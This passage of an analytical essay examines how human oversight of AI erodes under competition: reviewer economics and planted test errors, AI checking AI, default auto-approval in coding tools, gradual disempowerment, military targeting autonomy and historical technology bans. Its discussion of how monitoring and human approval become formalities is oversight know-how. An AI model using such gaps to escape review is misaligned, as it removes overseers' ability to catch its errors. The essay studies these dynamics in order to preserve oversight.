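| 0.2% | $600 |
| 0.02% | $6,000 |

The effort is worth only 36 cents, but the bonus is much larger because the company pays it on every correct booking, including those that needed no correction, and can't fine the dispatcher for incorrect ones. Real employers also rely on professional pride and the threat of dismissal, but that threat works only if somebody notices the missed errors.

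According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational organisation might respond to Bastani and Cachon's paradox by delaying adoption of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper solution, planting errors for reviewers to catch. If 5 per cent of bookings contained a planted error and the dispatcher earned $24 for catching each one, the dispatcher would again choose to catch 60 per cent. This would cost the company an average of 72 cents a booking, however reliable the AI became. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

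### When unreviewed work pays

All these pressures affect the cost of review, and Catalini and colleagues compare that cost with the cost of AI labour. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task, c_A, falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of human review is

c_H = w × t/S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. A company can rent twice as much computing power tomorrow, but it needs years to double its experienced reviewers. If their wages rise faster than their experience speeds them up, review becomes more expensive even as reviewers improve.

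An actor has reason to use AI without review when

c_A < w and c_H > B

B is the most a company would pay for review. For example, a planner might charge $2,000 to design a warehouse network, while an AI does it for $50. If a proper review costs $1,500 and B is only $500, the company will use the AI's design unreviewed. B will be too low from society's point of view if customers or strangers bear part of any loss.

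Catalini and colleagues conclude that the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check will keep widening unless society invests in review. That conclusion depends on how much AI also helps reviewers. They accept that better tools for inspecting an AI's work could lower c_H, but they give no measurements of how fast either cost is changing.

They also warn against using AI to check AI, because they assume both will make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's test the automatic check did far better than people, but the commands were obviously dangerous, and shared blind spots matter more for subtle mistakes. Ghanem suggests measuring these blind spots by dividing the checker's miss rate on the AI's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from other sources. A result above 1 means the two tend to fail together. He adds that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming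 an opinion isn't independent of it either. A tired human reviewer may therefore share the AI's blind spots much as a second AI would.

### A defector nobody can name

Erosion can give an actor nearly all the speed it would gain by defecting. In the tender example, dropping the manager's one-hour review made the company up to 6.6 times faster. If the manager instead signs after one minute, the company becomes six times faster and can still truthfully say that a person approves every tender.

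A balanced augmentation world may therefore fail even if no one deliberately defects. Erosion also weakens the remedies that work against defectors. A regulator can't easily fine a company for ending human oversight if the approval records look the same as before. A rival that promised to keep its people for as long as others kept theirs can't tell when the promise has lapsed, unless it can detect that human approval elsewhere has become a formality.

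The AI's supplier may make the decision that reduces oversight. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. Software now approves the actions it classifies as safe, and Claude asks for manual approval if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Competing software companies that used the default received the change at the same time, and none of them had to decide to defect.

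A manager who knows that the reviewers have stopped checking, and could plant test errors for 72 cents a booking, is still responsible for the erosion if they choose to do nothing. That choice is harder for an outsider to prove than a decision to dismiss the reviewers.

### Equal actors without human control

If oversight erodes at the same pace everywhere, the balance between actors can survive, just as it can when every freight company copies a defector. In both cases, the dispatchers lose their influence over what the companies do.

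Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility for whole societies in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power and institutions have less reason to respond to them. These losses can reinforce one another. For instance, companies that no longer depend on human workers could use their wealth to influence the government, which would then be less able to protect people from those companies. The loss of human influence could become permanent without any AI seizing power or any actor dominating the rest.

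People with capable and loyal AI advisers might notice this happening and stop it. But a company or state that restored real review by itself would take on the disadvantages alone, so noticing the problem may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue qualitatively and don't establish how much human participation institutions need to keep serving people.

Oversight may erode unevenly. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, though the people who adopted it may already have been more productive. If less review does raise output, careless actors will gain on careful ones without anyone announcing a change of policy. Shared tools can make the erosion more even, because a supplier's new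 default can reduce oversight among all its customers at once.

Erosion may also be harder to reverse than defection. Commonwealth Bank cancelled its 45 job cuts within weeks. A company can make reviewers' approval compulsory again overnight, but that won't restore the skills they have lost. In the worked example from Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stopped using AI completely would need about 2.3 years to recover half of the lost skill.

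## The military shift from approving to supervising

Armed forces have written rules on who may fire a weapon and when, so a loss of human approval should be easier to trace in a military than in a freight company whose dispatchers have stopped reading the quotes. The United States publishes more of its rules than most countries do. Those rules have never required a person to approve every attack, and since April 2026 US military planners have described a future in which people mainly supervise.

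### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that a person has chosen. Developers must design both kinds so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

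The directive turns this phrase into several duties. Developers must test a weapon against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. Operators need clear ways to switch its functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them.

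None of this requires a human to approve each attack, and the directive bans no type of weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. Suppose a commander sends ten drones to destroy any tank they find in one valley during the next half hour. The commander has used judgment about the place, the time and the kind of target, and the senior officials might consider that appropriate even though nobody would approve the attack on any particular tank.

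Many systems, including semi-autonomous weapons and most supervised missile defences, don't need the senior officials' approval, and cyber weapons fall outside the directive altogether. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the process for "urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes an official as saying that it had since begun, but he would not discuss details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon.

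### The 2026 doctrine and memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine describes today's systems as "human in the loop", because a person starts each action. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

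This is the defector argument in an official document, though only as a prediction about what rivals might make necessary. The chapter doesn't authorise any weapon. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The meaning of the first statement depends on which decisions count as critical. If the decision to open an attack is critical but the choice of each vehicle isn't, the drones in the valley would be consistent with it. The second statement is firmer but hard to reconcile with the automatic mode of the Phalanx ship gun, unless the Pentagon doesn't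 count that older software as AI.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), accuses competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no example. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one without making it public.

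The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no supplier can switch off or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. Liang writes that in January, before the memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. Anthropic reduced human approval for its customers when it changed the default in Claude Code, but in this dispute it tried to preserve human approval and the Pentagon objected.

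A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put tighter rules into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it would require supervision but not a person's approval of each attack.

Supervision also requires people to do it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's principles for responsible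 AI had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But if monitoring is to replace approval, it is worrying that some officials don't know whether their systems will be monitored.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the lesson he drew from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" rather than for one type of drone. An internal memo set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial working capability, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare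 Command*.

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept. The president can create it alone, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress may have to pass a law to give it the buying powers Hegseth wants.

The command's name suggests a bigger break with human control than does its approved mission, which is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable "unmanned" systems. An unmanned drone may still have a pilot watching a screen. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

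Large numbers of drones could still end human approval indirectly. If one operator ran 20 drones and each needed a decision every minute, the operator would have three seconds for each decision. The command could either train more operators or let the drones make more decisions themselves, and Hegseth's plan leaves both options open.

### How a Ukrainian drone finishes an attack

In Ukraine the immediate pressure to automate comes from electronic jamming. Many Ukrainian attack drones now have a function called target lock, which UNIAN describes on the basis of interviews by Business Insider. An attack on a lorry might go like this:

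1. The pilot flies the drone by video link and chooses the lorry.
2. The pilot marks it on the screen, and software on the drone starts to track it.
3. Russian jamming cuts the link, or the drone loses its satellite signal in a steep dive.
4. The software keeps the lorry in the camera's view and steers into it.

In many drones, AI takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. During that time, the person who approved the attack can't call it off if a bus pulls up beside the target, much as a gunner can't recall a shell. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone would probably count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, so it wouldn't need the senior officials' approval.

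A drone can be designed to stop when it loses contact. UNIAN also describes Blaze, a Latvian interceptor that finds and follows enemy drones by itself but waits for a person to confirm the attack. If it loses contact, it destroys itself, so the manufacturer gives up some interceptions to keep a person in control of the attack.

#### Hit rates and numbers

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. These figures come from people involved in the war, not from controlled trials, and manufacturers have a reason to quote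 high hit rates.

Even a smaller improvement would be hard to turn down. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100. Without the guidance, at a 15 per cent hit rate, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. With it, at 75 per cent, each hit costs $800. If guidance raised the hit rate only to 30 per cent, a hit would still cost less, at $2,000.

But adoption was slow at first. According to Bondar, about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or 0.5 per cent, were AI-enhanced. By 2026 UNIAN was describing target lock as common, though it gave no percentage. It also reported the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that one company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor's attack. That figure is the share of the work done by the software, not the interceptor's hit rate. The operator still chooses the target and orders the attack.

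### The fibre-optic drone

Fibre-optic drones offer another way to defeat jamming. The drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the pilot's commands. Because there is no radio link to jam, the pilot can see the target and change course until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent.

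| Type of drone | Who picks the target | Can it attack through jamming? | Can a person stop it in the last seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | Pilot | No | Yes, while the link lasts |
| Fibre-optic | Pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Radio-controlled with target lock | Pilot | Yes, after the lock | Not once the link is lost |
| Searches for targets by itself | Software, from a list of target types | Yes | Only if a link survives |

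The cable is probably the best evidence from this war that rivals can answer an opponent without replacing their humans. Russia began using cable-controlled drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine copied them. Competition spread these drones quickly, as the defector argument predicts, but they give the pilot more control than a radio-controlled drone with target lock does.

The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and the cable has limits. It adds weight, can snag or break, and usually reaches a few tens of kilometres at most, so it can't replace the radio or satellite link of a drone that flies 200 kilometres. Each drone also still needs a pilot, so the cable doesn't ease the pilot shortage. UNIAN reports that Ukraine's smaller army hopes autonomy will eventually let one person control many drones. The cable might have been enough if jamming were the only reason to automate, but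 the wish to use fewer people could remain even after jamming is solved.

### Drones that pick their own targets

Some drones already do more than follow a target that a pilot has marked. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and attacked several air bases, hitting 41 aircraft by its own count. People had chosen the bases in advance, but according to Ukraine, software kept some drones on a planned route after they lost their signal, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected their targets.

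UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes drones that can search for targets matching stored images of tanks and other vehicles. One expert in the article says that AI helps to select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike that Ukrainian units show on video, but another says that AI can't yet decide which vehicle is worth hunting and can only head for whatever most resembles a stored image. Irina Terekh, who runs the weapons maker Fire Point, says that her company uses both in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs, but that a person should make the final decision.

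Russia and Ukraine can each accuse the other of being the first to use autonomous drones. In 2023 the maker of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had carried out a small number of attacks without human control. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and choose targets by itself. The first claim comes from a company selling the drone and the second from Russia's enemy, and neither shows how often the drones chose the right targets.

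### Approving a target in 20 seconds

A person can also choose targets in name only. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it had marked about 37,000 people. According to the interviews, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

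The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and nobody has published records showing how long approvals took.

The American evidence is less dramatic. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an operator using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, could sign off on 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, so human review could still add a lot. Once the software is usually right, operators might stop checking its targets, as some coders stopped reading permission requests.

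A lack of staff needn't force anyone to approve targets this fast. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. If the total was 200,000, that is about 245 a day. One officer spending 20 seconds on each could check them all in about an hour and a half. Spending half an hour on each would take about 15 officers working eight-hour days, and two hours on each would take about 61. A large army could assign that many, although some targets would move before the officers had finished. Commanders who accept a 20-second check are therefore, to some extent, choosing speed over review.

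Rules about weapons may not apply to this software. Directive 3000.09 exempts systems that aren't weapons, which could include a program that draws up a target list for crewed aircraft. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that governments should treat the whole chain of software, from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. Otherwise a state could keep a pilot in every aircraft and an officer at every approval step while the software made most of the choices.

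### What other states say and do

**Israel** says people remain responsible for attacks, but it has long made a weapon that chooses its own targets. The Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area, looks for enemy radar signals and dives on the source. Israel sold it to several countries in the 1990s, including China, which later displayed a very similar weapon of its own.

**China** said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, involve no human control at any stage, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn to exceed what people expect of them. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding a stop button would make it acceptable. Little is publicly known about how much autonomy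 Chinese forces use.

**Russia** has opposed new binding rules for years and says existing law is enough. Its practice seems close to Ukraine's. UNN's experts see no basic difference between the two sides' AI drones, though one expert puts Russia a step or two behind in some areas.

Britain said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also said that weapons which identify and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this leaves room for supervision. The policy may be loosening. Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, according to a Financial Times report summarized in a one-line item in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*.

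At the Geneva talks in November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the quick binding rules that nearly 100 countries wanted, and Britain also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

### Defection, drift or a limit that held

Most of this record looks like several armed forces moving in parallel because they face the same jamming, shortage of people and excess of data. It is hard to name a state that removed its people first and forced the rest to follow. The American doctrine and memorandum both cite rivals, but neither identifies a weapon that has beaten American forces because it acted without approval. A government can use the defector argument to justify a change it wants for other reasons, and rivals who read its documents may then do the same.

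The Harpy is a useful test because it has been on sale for more than 30 years. China apparently copied it, but armed forces in general didn't respond by taking people out of target selection. The Harpy attacks only radars, which can be detected by their transmissions and are rarely civilian. If anyone could build an autonomous weapon that distinguished soldiers from farmers, it would put far more pressure on rivals.

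Ukraine and Russia have copied each other much faster, but both adopted target lock and fibre-optic cable to counter jamming, not because the other side had stopped using pilots. The war therefore shows that armies at war copy what works within months, but not yet that removing the person works.

The limit on choosing targets has mostly held in Ukraine. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now studies battlefield lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system on the battlefield still had a human in the loop to a considerable extent. The limit is weaker at long range, where cables don't reach and links often fail. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, it also meant little for many of the strikes in Gaza.

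It may also have held more for practical reasons than moral ones. An expert quoted by UNN warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians. That reason for keeping a person weakens as the software improves, as with the freight company's dispatcher. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, expects robots to carry out "practically autonomous" operations in combat within 12 months. If these robots perform better than piloted drones and Russia responds by removing its own pilots, that would be the first clear military case of one defector forcing another to defect.

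## Past renunciations of useful technologies and whether they lasted

If Russia did remove its pilots because Ukraine had removed its own, one defector would have ended a limit that both sides had mostly kept. Governments and scientists have held back from other useful technologies before, and someone has often broken the limit. Six well-known cases can be compared by how much those who held back gave up, who could defect, whether others would notice, what happened and how long the restraint lasted. Defection here means breaking a limit on a technology, whether or not that removed people from a task.

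### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous case, Japan giving up guns, is largely a myth. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan mastered firearms in the sixteenth century, went back to the sword after 1637, and did without guns for more than 200 years, until American warships arrived. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

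*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains that Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government of the time, licensed guns and controlled the main gunsmiths, but farmers kept shooting the boar and deer that ate their crops.

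The restraint that did last was on how people used their guns. Lords and villagers were both armed but rarely fired on each other during protests. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally prohibited lords from shooting at villagers unless the villagers had used guns first. Lords also feared losing their legitimacy if they shot. Everyone could hear when someone broke the restraint by firing, and a central government was ready to punish it.

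Japan was also at peace and had little contact with foreign rivals, so its rulers lost little military advantage by neglecting new guns. Once foreign warships threatened the country in the 1850s, the domains hurried to buy modern weapons. The case therefore offers little evidence about restraint among competitors.

### Battleships after 1922

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy were naval rivals, but in the Washington naval treaty of 1922 they agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, then the most powerful weapons at sea. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of these ships and Japan 315,000. New ships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries largely stopped building them for ten years. Each country gave up a great deal but saved money, and its rivals gave up ships too.

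Battleships were hard to hide because each took years to build in one of a few large shipyards, but countries cheated in smaller ways. In 1936, British dockyard workers repairing the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* at Gibraltar found it was well over the weight limit. The treaty also limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed in building them.

Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, nearly twice the old maximum size. The United States, Britain and France responded in 1938 by raising their own limit to 45,000 tons. One country's defection had ended the others' restraint after about 14 years, much as the copying argument predicts. But Japan had to give two years' notice and then spend years building, so its rivals had time to respond and it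 gained no decisive advantage.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile. The American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as the first disarmament treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. The convention allowed defensive research and provided no inspectors.

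#### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention while secretly expanding its own programme. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Many of these facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan worth a billion dollars.

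The American renunciation evidently did not reassure Soviet officials. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the security services told weapons scientists that the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. In a stag hunt, each side has reason to hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same, and the unverified American promise did little to build that trust.

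Some people behind the programme also had their own reasons to want it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. A few scientists and generals may benefit from a defection that does little for their country, though game theorists usually treat a state as one player. The Soviet documents remain classified, so Zilinskas had to infer much of this from interviews and studies of how the Soviet military made decisions.

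Outsiders learned of the Soviet violation slowly. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) describes how defectors later revealed work on weapons made from smallpox and Marburg virus. The first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in 1989, and the United States and Britain protested to Moscow in May 1990. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, helped deliver the Soviet reply and later called it "a lie from beginning to end", according to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

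#### Why the others did not follow

Secrecy partly explains this, since a government can't copy a defection it doesn't know about. But the United States did not rebuild its arsenal even though American officials had strong suspicions from 1980 and solid evidence from 1989.

The United States could already use its nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons. Copying the Soviet biological programme would have added little to that deterrent. States without nuclear weapons could often rely on an ally that had them.

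Biological weapons were also hard to use. They take days to make people ill, depend on the wind, and may infect the attacker's own troops. Even within the Soviet defence ministry, one faction in the late 1960s thought the programme was ineffective, and unnecessary given the country's nuclear strength. The Soviet Union developed no biological weapons for the battlefield. Zilinskas suggests, based on what former weapons scientists told him, that one possible use was to spread disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war. That use would have offered little advantage outside such a war.

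Because the Soviet Union broke the treaty in secret, its weapons were even less useful. A government can't deter or threaten anyone with an arsenal it denies having, and very few Soviet officers knew enough to plan for its use. The Soviet Union paid for a huge programme and gained no visible power over its rivals.

The United States had another reason to renounce biological weapons. They are cheaper than nuclear weapons, so if they became normal, weaker states could threaten the United States more easily. The biologist Matthew Meselson made this argument to Nixon's government before the renunciation.

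For a state with a nuclear deterrent, then, restraint was probably the better choice whether or not others defected. This differs from both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and it explains how other states' restraint could last without inspectors or penalties. However, that restraint was never tested by a war in which the Soviet Union used the weapons successfully.

Like the Soviet Union, Iraq defected by developing biological weapons, which United Nations inspectors exposed in the 1990s despite Iraq's efforts to hide them. Smithson considers this proof that inspections can work. In 2024 the US State Department said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, which Russia denies. NTI credits the convention with helping to deter other countries, but nobody can count the programmes that would have existed without it.

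### Blinding lasers

A ban is easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapon. In 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could injure eyes several kilometres away, and the American army was developing its own lasers. That October, governments adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have since joined it.

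States gave up little by banning blinding laser weapons. The protocol allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle, and armies have plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. A small laser would be easy to hide, but using it would leave eye injuries that doctors could recognise. In 2003 someone in North Korea reportedly aimed a laser, probably a ZM-87, at two American helicopters. No arms race followed, and the ban has mostly held for about 30 years.

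### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed, and engineers finished the work in 1991. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that year, and de Klerk revealed the former programme in 1993. International inspectors then compared the uranium records with the remaining material and found no sign of hidden bombs.

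The bombs had lost much of their purpose by then. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. It may also have preferred not to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by its opponents. No neighbour had a bomb or was likely to gain from the decision, so South Africa's restraint has lasted more than 35 years without a rival acquiring the weapons it gave up.

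### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans in 2019 but did not go ahead.

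The defector in this case, He Jiankui, was an individual scientist, not a superpower. Many fertility clinics could attempt the same thing, and a parent and doctor could keep the editing secret. He Jiankui's experiment became public because a journalist found the trial's records and because he wanted recognition. A second couple in the experiment had an edited baby in 2019, bringing the total to three. Scientists had confirmed no others by the end of 2025, but nobody can rule out hidden births.

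By 2025 the restraint on heritable gene editing was under commercial pressure. In May three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on such editing. Later that year Preventive, an American start-up, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Parents can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases, so editing adds little for most of them today. Clinics would find it much harder to refuse editing that safely lowered the risk of common diseases.

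### What broader surveys add

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped found, collects similar cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who passed up a valuable technology because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The whole world would share that value, so a state that acted alone would capture only part of it and might take all the blame. According to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the group has also studied nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

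In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint works because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, as well as radiological "death dust" and nuclear-powered aircraft.

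Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Some look weak. His essay includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Japanese historians say never happened. It also attributes the early decline of electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, though poor batteries seem at least as likely a cause. Even if the list of successes were perfect, calculating a success rate would also require a list of failed attempts.

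### Whether people give up only what they don't need

Sceptics reply that lasting bans cover weapons of little use. Blinding lasers fit this view, and so do biological weapons for a country that already has nuclear ones. Battleships were valuable, and the limits on them lasted only 14 years. Submarines are a stronger example of a useful weapon that escaped its limits. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed not to sink merchant ships without first getting their crews to safety. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States ordered its submarine commanders to ignore that rule against Japan.

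The objection can become circular, since a weapon may look useless after a ban partly because nobody has spent money improving it. Maas points out that observers often assume a state gave up a technology only because it would never have worked. The American biological weapons programme was making progress when Nixon ended it.

People have also given up technologies that were plainly useful. Manufacturers relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and insulating foam, but governments phased them out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol because they destroy the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. The ban survived this cheating because manufacturers had substitutes and scientists could detect the gas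 in the air.

The sceptics are therefore right in the narrower sense that restraint tends to last when the technology given up adds little to what the actor keeps, such as a nuclear deterrent or a different refrigerant.

| Case | Advantage given up | Who could defect | Could others see it? | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Small in peacetime | Lords and villagers | Yes, when someone fired | People kept guns but rarely shot at each other in protests | Most of the period, to the mid-19th century |
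| Battleships | Large | Five naval powers | Yes, apart from smaller cheating | Japan left and the others followed | About 14 years |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Any state with modern laboratories | Poorly | The Soviet Union cheated and most others held back | More than 50 years, with violations |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Most armies | Through injuries | One reported incident, no arms race | About 30 years |
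| South Africa's bombs | Shrinking by 1990 | South Africa | Yes, with inspectors | It destroyed all six | More than 35 years |
| Edited embryos | Small so far | Many clinics | Poorly | One known breach, which courts punished | Under strain since 2018 |

### How autonomy differs

By the same reasoning, a balanced augmentation world should last longest where people with AI do nearly as well as AI alone. A company might accept a 1.2-fold gap, like the one between supervised and autonomous coding agents in Demirer and colleagues' study. A 6.6-fold gap, like the one in the faster version of the tender example, would be much harder to accept.

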